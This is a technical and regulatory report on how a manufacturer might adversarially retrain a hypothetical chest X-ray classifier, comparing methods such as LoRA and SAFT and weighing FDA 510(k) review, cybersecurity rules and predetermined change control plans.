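Fine-tuning means training an existing model further instead of starting again. In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) took networks already trained on ordinary photographs and briefly trained them further with PGD. This can change every parameter but takes far fewer passes through the data than full retraining.

They chose a short course because long adversarial training overfits. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, while on new images it peaked early and then fell. Their schedule starts with small updates and later shrinks them quickly, before the model overfits. They report that this takes 8 to 10 times less computation than full PGD training and gives better clean and robust accuracy.

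For the hypothetical chest X-ray product, that would cut one run of plain adversarial training from 77 GPU-hours to between 8 and 10, saving about $200. A research group with one graphics card would then finish the 25-run tuning programme in about 10 days instead of 94.

How well fine-tuning works may depend heavily on the starting model. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes fine-tuning a ResNet-18 to resist several kinds of perturbation at once. When the network was already robust to one kind, 15 epochs gave a robust accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 43.3% for a slower method. When it was an ordinary network, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robustness stayed lower. Resisting several kinds of attack is harder than the goal Jeddi and colleagues set, so these results don't contradict theirs. But most commercial classifiers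 are ordinary networks, so their manufacturers can't assume a tenfold saving.

Later updates can also undo robustness. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models during ordinary fine-tuning, without adversarial examples. On one photo dataset, accuracy under a 1/255 attack rose to about 25% in the first 400 steps, then fell to about 10% as training continued. None of these models started with a defence, so the experiment doesn't show how fast an adversarially trained model would lose robustness. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a robust product on images from a new scanner should still retest the product's robustness.

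### Retraining only the last layers

The early layers of a network, called the backbone, turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the final layers turn those features into a diagnosis. A developer can take a backbone that someone else has adversarially trained, freeze its weights and train only new final layers. A small perturbation that barely changes the features should barely change the diagnosis.

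This can take very little computing time, because the program computes the features once and then trains on the stored numbers. If ordinary training of the hypothetical product makes 30 passes through the data, computing the features takes about seven minutes of GPU time.

Retraining only the last layers fails if the backbone isn't robust. An attacker can then alter an X-ray of a collapsed lung until its features match those of a healthy one, and the later layers will produce the same output for both. Attacking the network while training only its last layers saves little computation compared with full adversarial retraining. With ten attack steps, the work falls by about 9%, from the equivalent of 23 forward passes to 21.

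The backbone also has to suit medical images, since one trained on photographs may miss faint signs of disease. For a product already on sale, switching to a new backbone replaces almost every weight in the device, even though the manufacturer trains only a few layers.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. If W is a layer's grid of weights, the new weights are

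$$W' = W + BA$$

where B and A are two much thinner grids. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 32, B has 768 rows and 32 columns, A has 32 rows and 768 columns, and together they have 49,152 trainable numbers, or about 8% as many. The developer can add the correction to the original weights after training, so reading an image takes no longer. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) contrasts this with visual prompt tuning, which trains extra inputs to a frozen model and adds computation for every image.

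The low rank that produces this saving also limits what LoRA can learn. A rank-32 correction can change the layer's response in only 32 independent directions, so it can't make all the necessary changes if robustness needs small changes in many more.

### Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, propose updating only a few individual weights, which can be anywhere in the network. They found that a minority of parameters account for a large share of the gradient in adversarial training. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85.2 million parameters, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. In a ResNet-50, the kind of network in the hypothetical product, the top 5% accounted for 43.15%.

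Their method, SAFT, selects the parameters as follows:

1. The program adversarially trains the model for one pass through the data, generating attacks against the current weights.
2. For each parameter θᵢ, it averages the size of the gradient, ignoring whether it is positive or negative:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\nabla_{\theta_i} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right|\,\right]$$

3. It selects the 5% of parameters with the highest scores. In transformers it searches only the main layers, so the selection is 3.6% of all the parameters in ViT-B.
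4. It freezes the rest and adversarially trains the selected parameters for 40 epochs.

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on which parameters are trained. On CIFAR-10, training a random 5% of them gave 11.92% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Training the 5% with the largest gradients on unaltered photographs gave 25.36%, and SAFT's selection gave 44.41%.

The next table gives clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

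| Network and images | Full adversarial training | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA in every case, and by a wide margin on TinyImageNet. It beat full adversarial training only with ViT-B on CIFAR-10, by less than half a point. For ViT-S and Swin-B, the paper reports a shortfall of about one point in robust accuracy and 2.5 points in clean accuracy, but its figures show larger gaps of two to three points under AutoAttack and nearly five points in clean accuracy.

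Wang and colleagues state that SAFT reduces neither training time nor FLOPs, the count of arithmetic operations. The program still calculates the gradient for every weight, then discards most of the gradients. A SAFT training step took 1.114 seconds, compared with 1.118 for full adversarial training, and the initial selection of weights adds another pass through the data. LoRA took 1.629 seconds per step because its extra layers have to run in every attack.

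SAFT does save memory, because it keeps the optimiser's records only for the selected parameters. Peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. The saving grows with model size, so it would help a developer whose large network barely fits on a graphics card. For the hypothetical product, with about 25 million parameters, the paper's formula gives a minimum saving of about 0.19 gigabytes with Adam, a common optimiser.

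The experiments used photographs of 32 or 64 pixels a side and no medical images. The parameters that matter for finding a small nodule may not be concentrated in the same way as those for recognising a truck. Even on photographs, the selection was only approximate. When Wang and colleagues repeated it at the end of training, about 42% of the chosen parameters were different.

### What LoRA did on medical images

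In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two models that outline organs and lesions. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and other partial updates on skin, bowel, brain and retinal images. They then added noise, blur, light reflections and other faults to the test images and measured how far IoU fell. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area they cover. It fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA, nearly twice the 0.025 drop with full fine-tuning.

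The result suggests that LoRA may be unreliable on poor scans. It is only indirect evidence of how well LoRA resists an attacker, because nobody designed these faults to mislead the model.

Most of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D. Under the common kinds of damage, it lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. On three of MedSAM's five datasets, LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning. Updating few parameters can't be the whole explanation either, because training only the decoder, the part that draws the outline, lost just 0.029 on average.

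LoRA was also often less accurate before any damage. On brain tumours, MedSAM had an IoU of 0.762 with LoRA and 0.878 with full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for the segmentation experiments, which may have been too low for LoRA.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) is a wider review of 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. It also found no consistent ranking among frozen, partly updated and fully updated models, so a manufacturer would have to compare the three on its own product.

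### Adding layers to a frozen medical model

Some developers build on a medical vision-language model, which links images with text, without access to the private data used to train it. *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RAN for this situation. RAN treats the model as a black box that turns an image into features, and trains a two-layer network on those features. Training keeps the new features close to the original ones, reduces overlap among them and pushes different diagnoses further apart.

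RAN corrects for adversarial images and captions in the data that the original model learned from. When a tenth of that data was adversarial, RAN scored 82.2 on chest X-rays, compared with 80.1 for a simple classifier on the same features. The main experiments don't test X-rays altered at the time of diagnosis. RAN probably wouldn't stop such attacks, because the frozen model would still turn an altered X-ray into misleading features. A hospital also couldn't use RAN on a sealed product that returns only a diagnosis.

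### Replacing the model with an ensemble

A manufacturer can also replace the network with a more robust one, such as a vision transformer, or with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Ordinary ensembles give limited protection because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same features, so the same attack often fools them all.

In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) used two methods to train networks that each read heart traces using different features. Decorrelation adds a penalty when a linear formula can predict one network's features from another's. Fourier partitioning gives each network a different range of frequencies from the trace. Neither method needs adversarial examples. Decorrelation added about ten minutes to the roughly 350 that each network took to train, and partitioning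 added almost no time.

On single-lead recordings, an ensemble with both methods had a clean accuracy of 85.58%, compared with 83.82% for an ordinary ensemble. Under a moderately strong PGD attack, the ensemble with both methods had an accuracy of 5.63%, compared with 53.34% for an adversarially trained ensemble.

The decorrelated networks disagreed more when they were wrong, which gives doctors a warning. The ensemble marked 68% of its mistakes under that attack as uncertain, averaged over all uncertainty cut-offs, compared with 16% for the ordinary ensemble. Its accuracy on clean 12-lead recordings stayed at 80.28%, while adversarial training reduced accuracy to 58.37%. The ensemble could suit a hospital where a doctor has time to check the uncertain traces. But every network in it is new, so the manufacturer would have to validate a new product. Reading each trace also means running several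 networks.

### Few parameters, many changed diagnoses

The share of parameters an update changes is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior changes. For example, the final layer of a classifier adds a constant to its score. That constant is one of the hypothetical product's 25 million parameters, but a large enough change to it would make the product classify every patient as healthy.

Researchers measure the difference in behaviour by counting negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are cases that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. Accuracy falls by the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, so the negative flip rate is at least as large as the fall in accuracy.

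Wang and colleagues don't report flips, but their accuracy figures give a minimum. Before adversarial training, ViT-B classified 96.26% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

| Share of parameters selected | Clean accuracy afterwards | Smallest possible negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.51% | 14.75% |
| 5% | 82.55% | 13.71% |
| 7% | 82.66% | 13.60% |
| All | 85.04% | 11.22% |

The smallest update has the highest minimum rate of changed answers. The true rates could rank differently, but updating 1% of the parameters changed more than 1% of the answers.

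An update can cause negative flips even when it improves the model overall. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports negative flips in both accuracy and robustness after updates that raised the average of each, so a new version can fail against an attack that the old one resisted. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in language models too, with more of them when the new version was only slightly better.

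The sample size for the non-inferiority test depends on these flips, not on the number of parameters. Among diseased patients, the discordance in the two-point test is the sum of the positive and negative flip rates, and the loss of sensitivity is the difference between them.

If a partial update halved the discordance from 6% to 3% without reducing sensitivity, the test would need about 590 diseased patients instead of 1,180. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, the manufacturer would save about $18,000 on labels, more than twice the cost of the whole tuning programme. But if the same update lowered sensitivity by one point, the test would need about 2,350 diseased patients. A manufacturer comparing updates should therefore consider how many diagnoses each one changes before considering how much computation it needs.

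### What would justify lighter testing?

If a manufacturer could prove that an update changes no patient's score by more than 0.05, and the threshold were 0.5, it would need to test only patients with old scores between 0.45 and 0.55, because no one else's result could change. But a defence that works has to change the scores of some attacked images by more than that. For example, the old model might give an attacked X-ray of a collapsed lung a score of 0.02, and the new model has to score it above 0.5. The proof would therefore have to cover only unaltered X-rays, and no known formula reliably separates them from attacked ones. In practice, the manufacturer has to test the update on a sample of patients to measure how much their scores change.

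That test can still be cheaper when the versions rarely disagree. The manufacturer can run both on unlabeled archived X-rays, then pay radiologists to read the ones where the versions disagree, plus a random sample to estimate how many patients have the disease. Among 23,600 consecutive X-rays, 6% disagreement would leave about 1,400 to read, and 2% would leave about 470. This method only compares the two versions, so it can't replace all the evidence on how well the new one performs.

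If a product has separate last layers for each disease, changing only the layers for pneumothorax and freezing the rest of the network guarantees that the results for every other disease stay identical. But such changes are the least likely to stop an attack on the shared backbone. LoRA and SAFT usually change weights throughout a network, so even the frozen layers receive different inputs and produce different outputs.

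A manufacturer can undo either a small update or full retraining. *Elytra* (2025) describes training a LoRA on adversarial examples and adding it to a frozen vision model as a security patch. The manufacturer can remove the patch if it causes trouble. After full retraining, it can restore the old model if it has kept the weights, which take up only about 100 megabytes for a ResNet-50.

Rollback also helps only after someone notices the problem. In a hospital that reads 300 chest X-rays a day, 5% of which show the disease, a two-percentage-point loss of sensitivity means one extra missed diagnosis every three or four days. The hospital would need about 11 weeks to see 1,180 diseased patients, and longer to confirm their diagnoses.

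Training can discourage negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Robustness-congruent training fine-tunes a model on adversarial examples while constraining it to stay robust on those the old version classified correctly. *MUSCLE* uses an adapter trained for compatibility with the old model. Both reduce negative flips, but *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found that eliminating them was infeasible even on small datasets. Its method keeps both versions and uses their confidence to choose between their answers. This could be dangerous for a security update, because an attack that made the old version confidently wrong might determine the final answer.

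The manufacturer still has to count the predictions that still flip after a smaller update, and the wider literature gives little support for skipping that count. Of the 705 studies that Phuntsho and colleagues reviewed, 173 had confirmed independent external validation and only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

### When the training data are gone

A manufacturer may no longer have the images used to train its model. A hospital's permission to use them might have expired, or the manufacturer might have bought the product without its data. The manufacturer then can't fully retrain the model without collecting a new training set, and a smaller update may be all it can afford. Jeddi and colleagues recommend adversarial fine-tuning when a developer can't repeat a model's original training.

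Partial updates can also work better than full fine-tuning when data are scarce. *Medical Image Segmentation* describes a skin-lesion experiment in which LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning with about 80% of the data or less. Training only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, outperformed full fine-tuning only below 20%. The paper also cites research in which the amount of data didn't explain which method worked best. The skin-lesion experiment used ordinary fine-tuning rather than adversarial training, which generally needs more data.

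A small replacement set may contain very few cases of some diseases. If 2.4% of chest X-rays show pneumonia, a set of 5,000 has only about 120 examples. The manufacturer could add unlabelled X-rays and use the old model's answers as labels, which would also make the new model less likely to change those answers. But the old model misses 10% of diseased patients, so the new one would learn to label those patients' X-rays as healthy.

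Lost records also make the final test harder. If the manufacturer doesn't know which patients were in the original training set, it can't be sure that an archived X-ray is new to the model. It would have to test on patients whose first X-ray came after the original training, or on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

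## When does a retrained model need new review in the United States?

A manufacturer that adversarially trains a diagnostic model already on sale will almost certainly need new FDA clearance before it can ship the retrained model. The FDA lets manufacturers make security fixes without a new submission, but only if the fix has no other effect on the device, and adversarial training usually changes some diagnoses on ordinary images. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can cover later rounds of retraining with a single review. The manufacturer then avoids the fee and the wait for each update, but still has to test it.

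### The legal threshold

If the hypothetical chest X-ray classifier reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, as most AI devices do, federal regulations require a new 510(k) for a major change in its intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The FDA's guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software. It isn't binding, but it shows how the FDA is likely to judge a manufacturer's decision about whether to submit.

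If the manufacturer's risk assessment concludes that retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer has to submit the change for review, even if every routine test then goes well. Passing the non-inferiority test for sensitivity doesn't remove this requirement, although the result would be an important part of the submission. A clear improvement may also need review, because the significant effect can be good or bad.

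The FDA treats a software change as a design change whether the manufacturer calls it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. A manufacturer that adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA) to its model and calls it a security patch therefore faces the same questions about new review as one that retrains every weight.

The manufacturer has to validate the change at its own expense and keep records that an FDA investigator can inspect, even if it submits nothing to the FDA. The answers to the FDA's questions determine only whether it also has to pay for a review and wait for the result.

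The threshold is lower for the highest-risk devices, which need premarket approval (PMA) instead of a 510(k). Their manufacturers generally have to file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect isn't significant.

### The cybersecurity exception

The FDA's test has four main questions. The first is whether the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the software or the device. If so, the manufacturer can usually document the change and ship it. The FDA gives two examples: removing a vulnerability found during a routine security check, and encrypting a configuration file while adding a passcode and a timeout for remote users. In both, the manufacturer's own analysis found that nothing else about the device had changed.

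Adversarial training arguably meets the first half of this condition, because its purpose is to resist deliberate tampering. It fails the second half if the retrained model gives a different answer on an unaltered X-ray. This is true even if sensitivity stays at 90% because newly detected cases offset newly missed ones. A manufacturer that finds a side effect, even an unintended one, has to go on to the remaining questions.

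An adversarially trained model could qualify only if it changed its answers on attacked images and nowhere else. A manufacturer can't prove that by testing. If it ran both versions on 3,000 ordinary X-rays and they never disagreed, it could be 95% confident that they would disagree on less than about 0.1% of such X-rays. At a rate of 0.1%, a hospital that reads 300 chest X-rays a day would still get a changed result every three or four days. The FDA gives no rate below which it would ignore such changes.

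One of the FDA's general principles seems to conflict with the exception. If a manufacturer changes a device to significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, for example to reduce a known risk, the device will likely need a new 510(k) regardless of the four questions. Every security patch reduces some risk, so the principle could apply to all of them. The most sensible reading is that the exception covers fixes that leave the clinical function alone, such as encryption, while the principle applies to changes in how the device diagnoses patients. Adversarial training would then need review, because the exception would not cover it and the principle would apply.

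### Specifications, risks and performance

A change that fails the first question may still not need a new 510(k). The second question is whether the change only returns the device to the specifications the FDA last cleared. In one example, a laboratory system's software mishandled an invalid barcode character, although its specifications explained how to handle such characters. The manufacturer could correct this without a submission.

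A manufacturer would have a weak argument that retraining restores its classifier's specification if that specification is to detect 90% of disease on ordinary X-rays. The product already performs as cleared on those images, even if it detects less under attack. The argument would be stronger if the original submission had promised a particular sensitivity under a named attack, but the manufacturer would still have to assess what else retraining changed.

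The third question concerns risk and has two parts. The manufacturer first checks whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control. Serious harm includes any injury that needs professional treatment, so a missed collapsed lung qualifies. In one FDA example, a manufacturer adds a new calculated measurement to a brain monitor. Misdiagnosis was already a known risk, but an error in the new calculation would be a new cause of it, so the manufacturer has to submit the change for review. A retrained network could likewise miss disease for new reasons. Its manufacturer might reply that the risk is still controlled because a radiologist also reads every X-ray.

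The second part is harder to avoid. A manufacturer will likely need a new 510(k) if it adds or changes a safeguard because the change is necessary to prevent serious harm. It likely won't need one if the old safeguards were already adequate and the new one is only an extra. The FDA's example of an extra is printing more patient details on each page of a report whose pages already carried identification.

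To justify the expense of adversarial training, a manufacturer would argue that attacks could seriously harm patients and that existing protection is inadequate. By the same argument, the retrained model is a necessary safeguard and therefore needs review. If the manufacturer argues instead that hospital network security already controls the risk, it weakens its case for retraining.

The fourth question is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functionality or performance. In the FDA's closest example, a manufacturer improves an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care. The improvement changes the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity, so the manufacturer has to submit a new 510(k). The FDA adds that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance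 indirectly. Retraining every weight in a diagnostic network is hard to distinguish from such a rewrite.

### Three changes to the hypothetical product

The table applies the four questions to full adversarial retraining, a median filter placed before the unchanged model, and a partial update such as SAFT, which changes about 5% of the parameters. The answers are interpretations of the guidance, not FDA decisions.

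| Question | Full retraining | Median filter | Partial update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | No, it changes ordinary diagnoses | No, it can erase small lesions | No, unless no ordinary diagnosis changes |
| Does it only restore the cleared specifications? | No | No | No |
| Does it alter a serious risk or add a necessary safeguard? | Probably | Probably | Probably |
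| Could it significantly affect performance? | Yes | Yes, for small lesions | Usually |
| Likely result | New 510(k) | New 510(k) | New 510(k) in most cases |

The filter leaves the model's weights untouched, but the FDA looks at the effect on the device, so putting the change in a separate program gives the manufacturer no regulatory advantage. A tool that checks a digital signature and warns staff about altered images would have a much stronger case for the exception, because it resembles the FDA's encryption example and doesn't change the image or the diagnosis. A detector that blocks 5% of ordinary X-rays has a weaker case, because those patients lose their AI result.

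For the partial update, the manufacturer's best argument is that the change can't affect most of what the device does. The FDA accepts that a change is less likely to have unintended effects in modular software. Separate final layers for each disease might count as modules, but protecting the classifier from attack usually means changing the earlier layers they share.

A manufacturer also can't avoid review by dividing a large change into small ones, because it has to compare each new version with the most recently cleared one, not with the previous update. If three updates each change the results of a different 2% of patients, the third version gives different results from the cleared version for 6% of patients.

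A manufacturer can separate changes that don't depend on one another. If it develops a login patch and a retrained model at the same time, it can ship the patch immediately and describe it later in the 510(k) for the model. Hospitals keep the old model until the FDA clears the new one, because the manufacturer can't legally sell the changed device before then. A real attack wouldn't automatically remove the need for clearance, because the FDA applies the same test to corrections made during a recall, and one that alters the device may need a new 510(k).

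### The fee and the wait

The FDA charged about $26,000 to review a 510(k) in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and about a quarter of that for small businesses. It sets new rates each October. It aims to decide within 90 days, but that excludes the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions, so reviews commonly take four or five months in total.

At that rate, the review fee for the hypothetical product is almost four times the $6,750 cost of computation, but less than the $35,000 cost of labelling the test images. For a vendor with 100 hospitals, the fee works out to about $260 per hospital. The manufacturer also has to pay people to prepare the submission and answer the FDA's questions.

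A single fee is unlikely to stop an established manufacturer, but the expense is harder to justify for one that retrains every year or has only a few customers. Five annual updates would cost $130,000 in fees at the 2026 rate, and each would reach hospitals several months after the manufacturer finished it.

### Getting approval before retraining

Congress created the legal basis for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The guidance lets manufacturers update AI devices without a new application for each change that the plan covers, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The device must remain safe and effective after the change, as the Congressional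 Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes.

A PCCP is optional, and the manufacturer has to submit it with an application for the device, so the hypothetical product would still need a first review. The manufacturer could use one 510(k) to request both clearance of the first adversarially trained version and approval of a plan for later ones. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't resolve problems with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still clear the device.

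The first part of a PCCP, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes, the reasons for them and the performance expected afterwards. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

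The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable. The first is improving measured performance by retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same type and range of input. The second is making the device accept new inputs, such as images from another manufacturer's scanner. The third is making certain changes in use, such as adding a claim about a particular group of patients after training on more of their data.

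Adversarial retraining is closest to the first kind, but the fit isn't perfect because its training images are artificially altered copies, not simply new data from patients. But the list isn't complete, and the FDA generally accepts changes intended to maintain or improve safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer can ask for the agency's opinion before submitting, which would be sensible here.

**The modification protocol.** The second part explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four activities:

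- For data management, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new images, and how it will keep the test images away from the people who develop the model. The test images should generally come from several hospitals that didn't supply the training data.
- For retraining, it identifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt an update, such as a certain quantity of new data.
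- For performance evaluation, it sets the measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits in advance. It compares the new model with both the original version and the latest one.
- For updates, it explains how it will install the new version, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

Comparing each retrained version with the original prevents a gradual decline. A model that lost one percentage point of sensitivity every year might, given enough patients, pass each comparison with the previous version and still be five points worse after five years.

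If the new model misses an acceptance limit, the manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the change out of the device. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as faulty testing equipment, but it can't keep retesting until the model happens to pass.

The third part of the plan, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together. For adversarial retraining, the main benefit is resistance to attack, and the main risk is missed disease on ordinary images. If the plan also allows a new type of scanner, the manufacturer should explain how that change affects the model's robustness, because a model that resists small alterations to images from one scanner may not resist them on images from another.

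### A sample entry for robustness retraining

The FDA's own example of a patient monitor offers a good model. The manufacturer retrains the monitor's AI on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version has to reduce them significantly, while its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original's. A plan for adversarial training could have the same structure, with a requirement for robust performance and a limit on any loss on ordinary images. These figures are illustrative and don't come from the FDA:

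| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the same ResNet-50 once a year on new X-rays from the intended patients, with ten-step PGD and a budget of 1/255 |
| What stays fixed | The network's architecture, the image size, the diseases reported and the intended use |
| Sensitivity on ordinary X-rays | No more than two points below the original or the latest version, shown by a non-inferiority test |
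| Specificity on ordinary X-rays | The same two-point limit |
| Sensitivity under attack | At least 70% under AutoAttack at 1/255, using the lower end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Specificity under attack | The same 70% limit |
| Attacks not used in training | No worse than the original under AdvDrop and a universal perturbation |
| If a limit is missed | Record the failure and keep the current version |
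| After release | Report the new performance to every hospital, monitor missed diagnoses and keep the old weights for rollback |

Using the lower end of the interval protects against a model passing by luck. With the 1,180 diseased patients the non-inferiority test needs, the model's measured sensitivity under attack would have to reach about 72.6% to meet the 70% limit. Testing those X-rays with AutoAttack would take about an hour at the three seconds per image estimated earlier, so computation is a small part of the expense.

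Every added limit also gives a good model another chance to fail. Suppose the plan has four main tests, for sensitivity and specificity with and without an attack, and a good model has an 80% chance of passing each. If the results were independent, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all four, it would need about a 95% chance of passing each, and the two-point sensitivity test alone would then require about 1,900 diseased patients instead of 1,180. In practice the results would be partly correlated, which makes the problem somewhat smaller, but a manufacturer still shouldn't use the sample size for a single test in a plan with several.

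The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. The simplest answer is to use new images each year, but labeling them costs at least $35,000 each time. Over five years, the plan could save four review fees, or about $104,000 at the 2026 rate, and four waits of several months. It wouldn't reduce labeling costs, because the manufacturer still has to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted.

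### What a plan doesn't cover

A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it, or if the manufacturer doesn't follow the agreed method. Under the sample entry, replacing the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, adding a median filter or training with a budget of 4/255 would each fall outside the plan. The ordinary rules would then apply, and the manufacturer would probably need a new 510(k).

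The FDA warns that deviating from a plan would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded under federal law, which can lead to seizure or a court order. A manufacturer may choose not to use the plan, or may submit an ordinary 510(k) for a change the plan already covers.

Changes to the plan itself usually need review too. This is a particular problem for security because attackers can use methods the manufacturer didn't list. If someone publishes an attack that defeats the model within the 1/255 budget, retraining against it may require changing the agreed protocol. The manufacturer could write a broader entry from the start, permitting retraining against any published attack within a stated budget. The FDA says more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, but it also wants each change to be specific. It is uncertain how much freedom the agency would allow for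 adversarial training.

The plan is also tied to a particular version of the device. In a January 2025 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff said that a manufacturer making a significant change outside the plan must include a plan in the new submission if it wants to keep using one. Their example was an imaging system that could be retrained to find lesions faster, provided its sensitivity and specificity stayed above set levels. As in the patient-monitor example, the retraining was meant to improve ordinary performance, not resistance to attack.

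Manufacturers can look for precedents in the public summaries of cleared devices. The FDA recommends that these summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. A competitor's approved plan that mentions adversarial robustness would be better guidance than the FDA's general examples, though the competitor may leave confidential details out of the summary.

### What the FDA asks about attacks

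Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for "cyber devices". The FDA describes these as devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. A classifier that receives X-rays over a hospital network will usually qualify. Its manufacturer must have a plan to monitor vulnerabilities after sale and address them within a reasonable time. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, says the submission must also list the product's software components and include the manufacturer's procedures for keeping the device secure.

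The law also requires manufacturers to provide patches on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. A manufacturer could have to fix a serious weakness quickly while also needing clearance for a fix that changes diagnoses.

These requirements apply to new applications, so retraining can make an older product subject to them. If the FDA cleared the classifier before the law took effect in March 2023, the 510(k) for the retrained model might be the first to need this security documentation. The manufacturer would have to list the components of software it may have written years earlier and set up a process for handling vulnerability reports.

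The amount of documentation depends on whether the change may affect cybersecurity, and the FDA's categories fit adversarial training poorly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect security include a new algorithm with the same architecture, software structure and connectivity. Adversarial training matches that description because it changes only the model's weights, but its purpose is security. Hogan Lovells adds that the FDA will consider known security concerns as well as the type of change. A manufacturer that claims its new model resists attacks should therefore expect to provide evidence, even if the change looks minor on the agency's list.

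Emergo by UL reads the cybersecurity guidance as leaving the thresholds for a new 510(k) submission unchanged. The guidance's recommendations apply even to devices that don't need a premarket submission, according to a copy published by the consultancy Innolitics.

The PCCP guidance deals more directly with attacks on training data than with attacks on a patient's image. The FDA asks what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to influence the model. It also asks which difficult cases the manufacturer will test, and these could reasonably include X-rays altered to fool the model.

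The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is more explicit. It lists model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), data poisoning and model theft among the threats to these devices. It was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when the agency listed it for completion in fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A final version could lead more manufacturers to test for adversarial attacks before they first apply, when they can add a defence without a separate review.

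### Does review delay fixes or catch harmful ones?

Review can delay security fixes that change a model's diagnoses. Ordinary patches mostly avoid this delay because the exception already covers them. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate a new attack in seconds, while the manufacturer may wait five months for permission to install a fix. The wait exposes patients to a known weakness and gives the manufacturer a reason to choose a less effective fix that avoids review.

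The case for review is that a harmful update affects all patients, including those no attacker would target. Suppose a hospital reads 300 chest X-rays a day and waits 150 days for a retrained model. If attackers alter one X-ray in 100,000, the rate assumed earlier for detectors, the hospital would expect 0.45 altered X-rays during the wait. If it instead installed the new model immediately and sensitivity fell by two percentage points, it would miss an extra 45 diagnoses over the same period, assuming 5% of X-rays show disease.

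On these assumptions, a harmful update does 100 times as much damage as the delay. Review would therefore be worth the wait if it stopped more than one harmful update in every 100 submissions, even if every altered X-ray led to a missed diagnosis that the new model would have prevented. Delay would do much more harm if an attacker had taken over an image archive, because hiding the disease on every X-ray that shows it could cause 15 missed diagnoses a day at a single hospital, or 45 in three days.

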